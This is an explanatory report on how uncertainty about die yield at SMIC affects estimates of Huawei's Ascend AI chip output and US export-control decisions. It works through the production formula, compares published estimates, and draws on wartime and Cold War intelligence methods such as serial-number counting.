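# Yield uncertainty in government estimates of AI chip production capacity

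## What is being estimated and why chip yield matters

AI chip production capacity is the number of AI chips a country or company can make in a year. The US government uses estimates of it when deciding which chips American firms may sell to China and which chipmaking machines Chinese factories may buy. Governments that subsidise chip factories at home also need these estimates to judge how much output the money will bring.

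An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a finished package used to train or run AI models. It contains memory and one or more pieces of computing silicon, called dies. People also use "chip" loosely to mean a single die. Many accelerators contain two computing dies, so a count of dies can be double the count of accelerators.

Much of the difficulty in these estimates comes from yield, the share of dies on a silicon wafer that work. Manufacturers rarely disclose it, and outside figures for the same factory can differ by a factor of two. This disagreement matters because output is proportional to yield, so a factory that raises its yield from 20 to 40 percent gets twice as many working dies from the same wafers.

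### Who makes what

OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* divides chip production into four broad steps: design, wafer production, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Different companies usually handle different steps. Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market for AI accelerators, designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to make them. A foundry manufactures chips to other firms' designs.

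Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, makes the Ascend line of accelerators. US export controls have largely cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. It is also increasingly turning to CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is still building up production of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that most AI accelerators need.

### From wafer to accelerator

Production starts with a wafer, a blank disc of very pure silicon, normally 300 millimetres across. In the factory, or fab, machines lay down a thin film of material and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. They then shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, develop the pattern, and etch away the material it leaves exposed. They repeat this layer by layer until the wafer carries trillions of transistors and the metal wiring that connects them. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a US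 think tank, describes hundreds of steps, while Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* (2025) describes thousands, spread over several weeks. The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter this process each month.

The machines process the whole wafer at once, so a wafer full of defective circuits takes about as much factory time as a perfect one.

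A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, working or not, is the gross dies per wafer. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates roughly 80 for Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has an area of about 666 square millimetres. Test equipment then sorts the dies. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 came out fully functional at SMIC, which is a die yield of 20 percent. Some of the others worked with reduced performance and some did not work at all, but CSIS did not know the proportions.

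Yield depends on whether those partly working dies are counted. Designers often build in spare circuits so that a defect disables one part of a die and leaves the rest usable. Nvidia can switch off parts of a die by blowing tiny fuses, and it finds buyers for the weaker versions. CSIS reports little demand for Huawei's weaker versions. Two firms with identical wafers could therefore quote different yields, depending on what each is prepared to sell. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) presents a cost model for chip designers in which the share of dies that pass testing is typically higher than the share that are actually good, because no test catches every fault.

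Good dies go on to packaging. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI accelerator in 2025, combines two 910B dies with stacks of HBM, each made of memory dies bonded on top of one another. The 910B dies and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them. If memory is scarce, finished dies sit in storage and memory becomes the binding constraint, the input that limits total output.

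Packaging has its own yield, separate from die yield. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, and each failure can ruin two good dies and their memory. Assembled chips go through a period of high heat and voltage to weed out weak parts, then electrical tests, then trials that imitate a customer's workload. Chips that pass go onto circuit boards, then into servers and data centre racks.

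CSIS's figures are 80 gross dies per wafer, a 20 percent die yield, two dies per package and a 75 percent packaging yield. If memory is plentiful, one wafer would give 16 good dies, enough for eight packages, of which six would work. With a die yield of 40 percent and everything else the same, the wafer would give twelve working packages.

### Why large dies fail more often

Fabrication defects come from stray particles, faulty equipment or small shifts in conditions, and they occur roughly at random. Engineers describe their frequency by defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre that are serious enough to make a chip fail. The effect of a given defect density on yield depends heavily on die size.

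Suppose 100 fatal defects fall at random across the dies on a wafer, so that some dies take several hits and others take none. If the wafer holds 450 small dies, roughly the number for a phone processor, about 360 of them (80 percent) survive on average. If it holds 80 large dies, only about 23 (28 percent) survive on average. The factory produces the same number of defects per wafer in both cases, but a larger die is more likely to be hit.

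Published figures for real chips follow the same pattern, with lower yields for larger dies. CSIS estimates that SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors is between 50 and 70 percent, compared with its estimate of 20 percent for Ascend dies. On TSMC's own 7-nanometre process, roughly 41.5 percent of Nvidia's large dies were free of defects in 2020, while a small Apple phone processor yielded above 90 percent at around the same time. (Labels such as "7-nanometre" name a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors.) The research group Epoch AI calculates that if a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone die yields 70 percent, an 800-square-millimetre die with the same defect density would yield 12 percent. Analysts therefore need to correct for die area before using one product's yield to estimate another's.

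Designers can raise yield by shrinking the die. Huawei's 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres where the 910C used two of about 665, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Smaller dies leave less computing silicon in each package unless the designer adds more of them, and each added die increases the chance of an assembly failure. Designers can also include spare circuits to replace defective ones. The American firm Cerebras makes a processor of 462 square centimetres, close to the size of an entire wafer, and divides it into very small cores so that each defect disables only a tiny part of the area. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) describes the result as almost full yield. Die size is a strong guide to yield, but an analyst also needs to know how well the design tolerates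 defects.

### Capacity, production, shipments and computing power

Public debate about Chinese AI chips often confuses four different quantities. In June 2025 a senior US official gave Congress a figure for Huawei's Ascend output that year. The news report *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) discussed this figure as what Huawei could produce, as its production capacity and as the number of chips it would deliver, which can be very different numbers.

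Installed capacity is the number of wafers a factory could process if all its equipment were in full use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Not all of this capacity goes to AI chips, because Huawei also needs advanced silicon for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. The share that goes to AI chips is called the allocation. In SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend AI chips take at most 20,000 wafers a month. New capacity also takes time to become useful, because a production line must pass checks, known as qualification, before customers rely on it. SMIC (2026) told investors in August that it would speed up the qualification of newly added capacity.

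Actual production is the number of working accelerators finished in a given period. Epoch AI allows five months between a wafer start and a finished chip, so a wafer that enters the fab in September counts towards the next year's output. Production can also include parts made elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend units in 2025, but a teardown of the 910C found computing dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for shell companies acting on Huawei's behalf. A year's production may therefore be a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make on their own.

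Shipments are the goods sent to customers, and they differ from production whenever stocks grow or shrink. SMIC's published results illustrate the gaps between capacity, production and sales. According to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), SMIC had a monthly capacity of 1.117 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, ran at 97.3 percent of capacity and sold 3.03 million wafers. (It converts all its wafers into equivalents of an older, 200-millimetre size.) Three months at that capacity would come to 3.35 million wafers, and 97.3 percent of that is 3.26 million. Capacity grew during the quarter, so both figures are slightly too high, but sales were still well below either. These results cover the whole company, whose output is mostly ordinary chips for appliances, cars and phones, so they can't be used to work out Ascend production.

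Total computing power matters most for judging what AI models a country could train or run. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that began shipping in 2022) with the same peak computing rate. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million Ascend units from Huawei and 5.9 million accelerators from Nvidia, which puts Huawei's total at about a quarter of Nvidia's. In H100-equivalents, the same estimates are 880,000 and 23 million, which puts Huawei's total below 4 percent of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, combines chip performance with production estimates in this way to argue for keeping export controls. The conversion compares specifications on paper and leaves out memory and software, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to make its real performance worse than the measure suggests.

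Yield comes between capacity and production in this sequence. An analyst who knows exactly how many wafers SMIC can start, and how many of them go to Ascend, still cannot determine how many accelerators result without knowing the yield.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look yield up

A foundry measures its yield on its own test machines and has little reason to share it. Yield largely determines the cost of each working die, so a customer who knew it could bargain harder, and a competitor could tell how far ahead or behind they were. SMIC has another reason to keep its yield secret, because according to CSIS its use of American equipment to make 7-nanometre chips already breaks US law.

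Outsiders have to rely on sources who claim to know the yield. CSIS's industry sources put the Ascend yield at 20 percent in early 2025. The *Financial Times*, citing two anonymous individuals, reported in February 2025 that it had risen to about 40 percent. CSIS's sources rejected the higher figure. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted partly working dies as good ones, in which case both figures could have come from the same wafers.

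Manufacturing tools are easier to track than yield. Only a handful of companies, most of them outside China, make the most advanced tools, and their sales appear in export licences, customs records and company accounts. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. Epoch AI notes that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Sales records can still mislead, because tools can be moved after delivery. CSIS's sources described machines moving to SMIC's main advanced plant from other Chinese factories, some of which had told American suppliers that they would make only older kinds of chip. But investigators can at least look for a machine, whereas a fab's yield can double without anything crossing a border.

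An official's estimate of Chinese AI chip output therefore rests partly on shipping records and partly on hearsay. How much should uncertainty about yield widen the range of that estimate, and when should it change a decision?

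## Calculating AI chip output from wafers

Doubt about yield reaches the final estimate through a short calculation. An analyst starts with the number of wafers a factory processes each month and multiplies by a series of factors to arrive at finished chips:

chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × allocation × gross dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

A report that Gregory Allen wrote for CSIS in March 2025 contains a value for each of these terms for the Ascend 910C.

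| Term | Meaning | Value for the 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 300-millimetre wafers started on SMIC's 7-nanometre process | 50,000 |
| Allocation | Share of those wafers that go to AI chips | 100 percent (hypothetical) |
| Gross dies per wafer | Whole dies that fit on a wafer, working or not | 80 |
| Die yield | Share of dies that work fully | 20 percent |
| Packaging yield | Share of packages that still work after assembly | 75 percent |
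| Dies per package | Computing dies in each finished chip | 2 |

The first row is the number of wafers started, which may be fewer than installed capacity allows. It refers to 300-millimetre wafers, whereas SMIC publishes its results in 200-millimetre equivalents. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, so using SMIC's figures without converting them would overstate the number of wafers by that factor.

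### How many dies fit on a wafer

Gross dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use a standard approximation, in which D is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die:

gross dies per wafer ≈ π(D/2)² ÷ A − πD ÷ √(2A)

The part before the minus sign is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, which is how many dies would fit if no silicon went to waste. But dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some dies would hang over the edge. The part after the minus sign corrects for these incomplete dies. It equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

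Allen gives the area of the 910B die as 665.61 square millimetres. A square die of this size has a diagonal of about 36.5 millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,686 square millimetres and a circumference of about 942 millimetres, so the formula gives 106.2 minus 25.8, or 80.4. Only whole dies are usable, so this rounds down to 80, which matches CSIS's estimate. Without the correction for dies lost at the wafer's edge, the result would be 106, about a third too high.

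Large dies waste more of the wafer than small ones. For example, the same formula gives 459 phone processors of 137 square millimetres per wafer, which would cover 89 percent of its area. The 80 Ascend dies cover only 75 percent.

The formula is slightly inaccurate because it treats dies as square and ignores both the gaps left for the saw and the unusable rim of the wafer. For example, if the outermost 3 millimetres were unusable, the formula would give 76 Ascend dies instead of 80. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compares several versions of the formula with exact counts for dies of different sizes and shapes, and works out adjustments to correct each version.

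An error of four dies in 80 hardly matters next to a twofold disagreement about yield. Die area is also easy to check, because anyone who gets hold of a chip can open it and measure. A more serious mistake would be to keep using 80 after Huawei has moved on to a different product. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and 143 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If the die yield stayed at 20 percent and the packaging yield at 75 percent, each wafer would give almost eleven working 950s, compared with six 910Cs. (This is an illustration, and it probably understates the difference, since smaller dies tend to have higher yields.)

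### The CSIS calculation

Allen's sources said that SMIC aimed to process 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. With 80 dies on each wafer, that would be 4 million dies a month. At the disputed 20 percent yield, 800,000 of them would work fully. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for 400,000 chips a month.

Allen stops there, adding that packaging would reduce the number further and that it was unclear how much memory Huawei had. Applying the 75 percent packaging yield gives 300,000 working chips a month, or 3.6 million a year. (These two totals are illustrations from CSIS's inputs. The report itself says only that full allocation would imply millions of 910Cs a year.)

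The 3.6 million figure assumes that SMIC would devote all its 7-nanometre capacity to Ascend chips, which Allen calls unlikely, so it should not be read as a forecast. Other analysts assume far fewer wafers. The 20,000 wafers a month in SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario would give 1.44 million 910Cs a year at CSIS's yields. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make only 7,000 wafers a month in 2025 of the kind used mainly for Ascend, which would give 504,000 at the same yields if every wafer carried 910C dies. The Morgan Stanley figure is weakly sourced, because Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took it from part of a bank report that a social media user had shared.

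The highest of these totals is about seven times the lowest, even though all three use the same yields. Part of the gap comes from timing, because 50,000 was a target for the end of 2025, while 7,000 was a figure for the year. But much of it comes from allocation, which outsiders also have to guess.

### What happens when yield changes

Output is proportional to yield, so with CSIS's other inputs, a yield of 40 percent would give 7.2 million 910Cs a year, and a yield of 10 percent would give 1.8 million. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that every other term stays fixed and nothing else runs short. When yield is low, a gain of a few percentage points can raise output considerably. A rise from 20 to 25 percent, for example, increases output by a quarter.

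A change in yield also has a larger effect on output when more wafers are processed. In the same illustration, one percentage point of yield changes output by 180,000 910Cs a year at 50,000 wafers a month, but by only about 25,000 at 7,000 wafers a month. Similarly, when Du and colleagues simulated chip production on an older process, the range of possible manufacturing costs widened as the production target rose, because a small change in yield affects the number of good chips on every wafer.

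In practice, a change in yield may change other terms. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC gives Ascend a fairly low share of its capacity because yields on such large dies are poor and phone processors make better business sense. If Ascend yields doubled, SMIC might give Ascend more wafers, and output would more than double. Or it might make the same number of working Ascend dies from half the wafers and use the rest for phone processors, and Ascend output wouldn't rise.

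The number of wafers a factory processes also affects its yield. CSIS notes that engineers improve their techniques by studying production results, so they tend to learn faster at a factory that processes more wafers. High wafer counts and rising yields are therefore likely to occur together, and an analyst who raises only one of them may underestimate how quickly output can grow.

Higher yield also adds little output in the short term if another component is scarce. SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to about 805,000 finished Ascend chips in 2025, even though SMIC and TSMC could supply dies for more.

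### Dies, chips, months and years

The most common error in using the formula is to confuse dies with finished chips. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is a similar number, 1.5 million Ascend units, but it counts finished packages. The 1.6 million dies are enough for at most 800,000 two-die accelerators.

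When two estimates for the same product differ by a factor of almost exactly two, one may be a count of dies and the other a count of packages. Product names can add to the confusion. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia announced a server system in 2025 as the NVL144, based on the number of dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, based on the number of packages, though the system was no smaller.

Dividing by two is also wrong for some products, such as the 910B, which has only one computing die. SemiAnalysis accounts for this correctly in an article on Huawei's servers, where it writes that the 2.9 million dies Huawei obtained from TSMC were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The 910Bs would use 800,000 dies and the 910Cs would use 2.1 million.

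Analysts can also confuse monthly and annual figures. In its September 2025 article on Ascend production, SemiAnalysis wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be needed to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million Ascend dies, even if all of them work. At CSIS's 20 percent yield, about 320,000 would work each month, or 3.8 million a year, so SemiAnalysis probably meant millions per year. This check requires only the die area and the wafer count, so it can rule out some claims even when the yield is unknown.

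### Capacity that grows during the year

The 3.6 million figure also depends on the simplifying assumption that SMIC made 50,000 wafers a month for a whole year. But that rate was the target for the end of 2025, and CSIS put SMIC's 7-nanometre production at about 20,000 wafers a month when the report came out.

Suppose SMIC ran at 20,000 wafers a month throughout 2024 and then increased steadily to 50,000 by the end of 2025. Its average for 2025 would be 35,000 a month. If every wafer went to 910Cs and yielded six working chips, SMIC would make about 2.5 million that year. Applying the year-end rate to the whole year would give 3.6 million.

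But not all of those chips would be finished in 2025. With Epoch AI's five-month lag, chips finished in 2025 come from wafers started between August 2024 and July 2025. SMIC would have started about 301,000 wafers in those twelve months, enough for 1.8 million chips. Correcting the timing therefore halves the estimate without changing the yield.

The error is largest when a factory is growing quickly. If a factory's wafer starts are constant, neither correction changes the annual total. Epoch AI made both corrections when it estimated how many Ascend chips Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and together they cut the estimate by a factor of four. CXMT's wafer starts for this memory were expected to grow sixfold during the year, from 5,000 to 30,000 a month.

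Timing errors can also lead analysts to misjudge yield. In the example above, someone who expected 3.6 million chips and later learned that Huawei had made 1.8 million might conclude that the yield was 10 percent when it was 20 percent.

### Packaging losses

Analysts can also go wrong by leaving out packaging losses or counting them twice. In the CSIS example, leaving them out gives 4.8 million 910Cs a year instead of 3.6 million. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.05 million 910Cs from TSMC dies counts every die, with no allowance for failed packages. With a 75 percent packaging yield, about 790,000 of them would work.

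An analyst can count packaging losses twice if a source gives a single yield without saying which production steps it covers. A die yield of 20 percent and a packaging yield of 75 percent combine to give an overall yield of 15 percent. An analyst who mistook that 15 percent for the die yield would multiply by 75 percent again and get 2.7 million chips instead of 3.6 million. CSIS avoids this ambiguity by stating its yield as a share of the dies on a wafer.

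The packaging rate is uncertain, but less so than die yield. Epoch AI uses 80 percent in its estimate of how much memory Huawei has used. Using that figure instead of CSIS's 75 percent would raise the annual total by about 7 percent, to 3.84 million.

Huawei's reported plans for 2026 show how much can depend on whether a figure includes packaging losses. With a 75 percent packaging yield, Huawei would need 1.6 million dies to finish 600,000 working 910Cs. That would use the entire reported die total, which also covers newer Ascend products, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*. Huawei may have expected packaging to improve, or the 600,000 may count chips before packaging losses. The newspaper adds that the projections reflect Huawei's inventory, so some of the dies may not be new production. An analyst would have to settle these questions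 before using the figures to estimate SMIC's yield.

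## Where governments get their figures and how they state confidence

Government analysts do the same arithmetic as outsiders, but they can use records that outsiders never see, such as export licences and intercepted messages. Most of these records help establish how many wafers a factory can process. Very few include a yield figure, so even these analysts may have to rely on someone who claims to know it.

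### What each source can show

The entries in this table are inferences from what each kind of source normally contains. They don't describe what US agencies have done in Huawei's case.

| Source | Capacity | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Export-licence files | Machines a factory wants to buy, and its stated purpose | Almost nothing |
| Equipment makers' shipment and service records | Machines delivered, and perhaps whether they are running | Indirect signs, such as purchases of inspection tools |
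| Allied governments | The same records for machines from their own countries | The same indirect signs |
| Satellite images | Size of buildings and pace of construction | Nothing |
| Human and intercepted intelligence | Production plans and wafer counts | The figure itself, if the source has access to it |
| Commercial analysts | Estimates from contacts in the supply chain | Second-hand figures |
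| Companies with an interest in the answer | Knowledge of customers and suppliers | Informed guesses, possibly slanted |

Gregory Allen's report for CSIS relies on government officials for the number of Ascend dies TSMC had made for Huawei's shell companies. Its figures for die yield, packaging yield and SMIC's wafer target came from other people, most of whom Allen describes as industry sources. This makes sense because TSMC's dies crossed a border, where governments can investigate, while SMIC measures its yield on its own premises. But officials may also have known SMIC's yield and chosen not to share it.

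Licence files are an incomplete record even of the machines that chipmakers have. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC obtained some tools from two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, which had promised American suppliers that they would make only older chips and had denied any affiliation with Huawei. Officials told CSIS that suppliers can often sell equipment in such cases without a licence, so an analyst who looked only at licence applications could have missed these machines.

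Equipment makers' records can provide indirect evidence about yield. Engineers use inspection and measuring tools to find defects and trace their causes. CSIS names a shortage of these tools as one reason SMIC had struggled to improve its yield. A large delivery of them would suggest that yield was about to rise, but would not indicate by how much.

Satellite images are useful when floor space limits production, as CSIS expected it would at SMIC's advanced plant once the new machines had arrived. Taylor Ogan, an investor in Shenzhen whom CSIS quotes, says anyone can see one of Huawei's new research sites on Google Earth. But satellite images don't show yield, because a factory looks the same from above whether 20 or 40 percent of its dies work.

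That leaves intelligence from human sources and intercepted communications as the only source in the table likely to contain the yield itself, for example in a factory's test report, but reliable intelligence reports are hard to tell from unreliable ones.

### Counting German tyres and tanks

Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, recalled that early in the war, secret sources and interrogations gave Allied analysts masses of contradictory reports. An analyst could find intelligence to support any rate of output for any German plant. Analysts therefore chose whatever figures seemed reasonable, so their estimates reflected their preconceptions.

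In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London tried a different method. British experts had collected markings from about 2,000 German tyres, taken from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps captured in North Africa. Each tyre carried its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year of manufacture. The codes were simple; one company, Fulda, used the twelve letters of "Fulda Munster" for the twelve months.

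Once the analysts could date the tyres, they could work out each month's output from the rise in serial numbers over that month. They used about 1,400 tyres from five companies, which together made over 70 percent of Germany's tyres, to estimate each company's production for almost every month from 1939 to mid-1943. The whole sample was about 0.3 percent of the tyres produced. By July 1944 the group had more than 11,000 markings and could cover 98 percent of the industry.

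The tyres also carried mould numbers, which the analysts used to estimate capacity. They worked out how many moulds each company had and multiplied by the number of tyres British manufacturers could make with one mould in a day. Analysts today similarly count a chip factory's machines and multiply by the number of wafers each can process. The serial numbers gave actual production, so no one needed to know how many tyres the factories had scrapped.

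Tanks were harder. The group gathered about 1,200 chassis numbers, many from captured log books and repair records. A central authority had given each manufacturer blocks of numbers, but manufacturers did not always use the whole block, so the analysts had to allow for gaps.

If a factory numbers its products from 1 without gaps, the calculation is short. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024), which extends the method to several factories, gives the standard formula, in which M is the highest serial number seen and k is how many items the analyst has seen:

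estimated total = M × (1 + 1/k) − 1

The highest number in a sample is usually a little below the true total, so the formula adds roughly the average gap between the numbers seen. If an army captured five tanks and the highest number was 100, the estimate would be 119.

After the war, German records made it possible to check the results for tanks.

| Month | Tanks made, from German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate |
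|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The worst of the three serial-number estimates was 39 percent too high. The conventional estimates were all more than four times too high.

### Whether analysts could count chips this way

In principle, the same method would work for AI accelerators. Suppose investigators examined ten Ascend 910Cs and the highest serial number was 400,000. If Huawei numbered them in order from 1, the formula would give a total of about 440,000. (This is an illustration with invented numbers.)

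Getting a fair sample would be much harder than it was in wartime, when armies left tanks on battlefields. AI accelerators sit in guarded data centres, and the few that reach a reseller may all come from the same batch. Serial numbers can also be unreliable. CSIS cites an investigation by the technology news site *The Information*, which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of Nvidia servers onto other machines before an inspection. Huawei could also defeat the method by numbering its products at random.

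A successful count would give the number of finished accelerators, including those with dies from TSMC, but would not reveal SMIC's yield. The count would often be more useful than the yield, because officials would no longer need the yield to work out how many accelerators Huawei has made. It would not help much, though, in forecasting what SMIC could make with more wafers.

To calculate yield, an analyst would also need the number of wafers. If each SMIC die carried both a serial number and a wafer number, the same formula could estimate both totals. For example, 1.6 million working dies from 100,000 wafers would be 16 per wafer, or a yield of 20 percent if each wafer held 80 dies. The method would require SMIC to number both dies and wafers in order and leave the numbers readable.

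### What the CIA knew about Soviet yields

During the Cold War the CIA tried to estimate Soviet chip production without captured equipment to count. The CIA's *Production of Semiconductor Devices in the USSR* (1959) put Soviet transistor production at 4.5 million in 1958, compared with 47 million in the United States.

The analysts mostly avoided the problem of yield by looking for figures on finished devices. For semiconductors as a whole, they used production figures from the Soviet press. A Soviet official visiting the United States gave a figure of 2 million transistors for 1957, and another official confirmed it the following year. The analysts based their 1958 estimate on information that the main transistor plant, Svetlana in Leningrad, was making about 500,000 a month in early 1959. For 1956 they had only an estimate of Svetlana's capacity, and they assumed that the plant had produced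 that amount.

By the 1970s the Soviet Union was making integrated circuits, and the CIA could no longer avoid the problem of unknown yields. It sent the Commerce Department's export-control office an update, *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974). Analysts added up estimates for individual plants to get 45 million monolithic circuits (with all components on one piece of silicon) and 40 million simpler hybrid circuits for 1972. But they warned that information on yield at individual plants was "practically non-existent" and that usable output was almost impossible to estimate.

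The CIA compared its total with the number of circuits the country seemed to need, rather than guessing a yield. Civilian users, mainly computer makers, would have needed 8 million at most, about a tenth of the estimated output. Military demand was probably small too, since some fairly new military electronics still contained individual transistors and even vacuum tubes. Quality also seemed poor, since the makers of the R-20 computer had to strip three others on the production line for parts to get one working. The CIA concluded that usable output was probably only a fraction of its estimate.

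The comparison with demand was a sensible check, but it would be less useful for Huawei. The check works when a country appears to make far more chips than it could use. If Chinese companies want more AI accelerators than they can get, demand doesn't put a useful upper limit on estimates of production.

The CIA's accuracy is hard to judge, and none of the evidence here tests its production figures. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR*, an article on a hobbyist site, describes very low yields on a memory chip. That fits the CIA's suspicions, but it covers only one product at one Soviet manufacturer. Forecasts of the technology gap are easier to check. The CIA later expected Soviet computing to fall further behind throughout the 1980s, and Asia Times puts the Soviet lag in electronics at seven to ten years by the end of that decade. Asia Times also reports that the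 United States had earlier thought the Soviets were within a few years of catching up.

### Has this kind of intelligence work declined?

Allen writes that US intelligence agencies were deeply involved in enforcing export controls during the Cold War and "delivered solid results", but that these capabilities have since "significantly atrophied" and urgently need restoring. He gives no figures for the decline, so outsiders can't easily test this claim. He does give figures for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It had fewer than 600 employees in early 2025 and a budget of just under $200 million to cover all controlled goods. In February 2025 the Justice Department also disbanded a unit that investigated companies for breaking sanctions and export controls.

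The Cold War record supports part of Allen's argument. The 1974 update shows that the CIA briefed export-control officials directly, and US analysts later counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviet bloc had acquired from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. But the agencies' role may have been smaller than he suggests. In a declassified CIA paper, a Director of Central Intelligence called their part in protecting Western technology "very limited" and described plans to strengthen it, including a new centre to assess technology transfers.

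Reviving this work would probably do more to track machines than to establish yields. In 1974, the CIA was already helping export-control officials but had almost no information on what share of Soviet chips worked.

### Nvidia's report and the problem of shared sources

Officials who lack good intelligence of their own may turn to companies for figures. In 2025 Nvidia argued in a report to the US government that Huawei's production and sales would soar if Nvidia remained shut out of China. The Wire China, a news magazine, reviewed the report and described its estimates.

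Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. It expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2026, with production reaching 50,000 a month. It also expected SMIC to be making several million of the less advanced 910B by 2027. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given Congress a far lower figure of 200,000 chips for 2025.

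The report cited estimates from CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several Wall Street firms, including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. It also cited Reuters on a stockpile of 2 to 3 million Huawei chips made by TSMC. It contained no new modelling by Nvidia.

The strength of the case depends on where each of the five respected sources got its information, though an official might judge it strong from their names alone. Few people know SMIC's yield, and those who write about it may speak to the same contacts or rely on each other's work. CSIS, for example, used SemiAnalysis's figures for the number of Nvidia chips owned by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Wire China did not trace Nvidia's figures to their origins, so how much they overlap is unknown.

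The overlap matters because a repeated report adds no new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks SMIC's yield is equally likely to be 20 or 40 percent. A source reports 20 percent, and the analyst believes such a report is twice as likely if the true figure is 20 as if it is 40. The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of 20 percent. If four more equally reliable sources independently report the same figure, the odds double each time and reach 32 to 1. But if those four are repeating the first, the odds should stay at 2 to 1.

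Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because analysts share some information and gather some of their own. When several equally reliable estimates are averaged, statisticians can express their worth as a smaller number of independent estimates:

equivalent independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which ranges from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 1.7. Adding more estimates with the same correlation would never raise it above 2.

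In 1959, the CIA had to judge whether two Soviet officials who gave the same figure of 2 million transistors were independent sources. The second official may have had separate knowledge, or he may have read the same ministry document as the first.

A government can also get its own figures back from an outside source. CSIS got its count of TSMC-made dies from government officials. If Nvidia gave that count to the government, an official who didn't know its origin could mistake it for outside confirmation. The units can also change between reports. CSIS counted dies, while Nvidia's report gave the stockpile in chips.

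Nvidia also had an interest in a higher estimate of Huawei's output, which strengthened its case for selling to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. A company can copy every figure accurately and still slant the overall picture by choosing the highest ones. The Wire China's account doesn't establish that Nvidia did this, but an official could check by comparing the report with estimates it left out.

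Allen, whose think tank was among those cited, told The Wire China that Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress with claims that were hard to believe. Allen supports export controls, so he isn't a neutral judge either. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, objected to how Nvidia interpreted the TSMC stockpile. He asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips at home. Nvidia declined to comment on the report, but a spokesperson said it was "a fact" that China could produce competitive AI systems.

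Nvidia's totals don't show what the yield is. For illustration, making 50,000 910Cs a month would take about 8,300 wafers at CSIS's yields, but half as many at a die yield of 40 percent. A government using the estimate to forecast growth would need to know which yield the original source assumed.

### Likelihood and confidence

*Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets rules for how US intelligence agencies present evidence of this kind. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including the sources' access to the information and any motive or bias. They must also separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations.

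When analysts express how likely something is, they must use one of two sets of terms:

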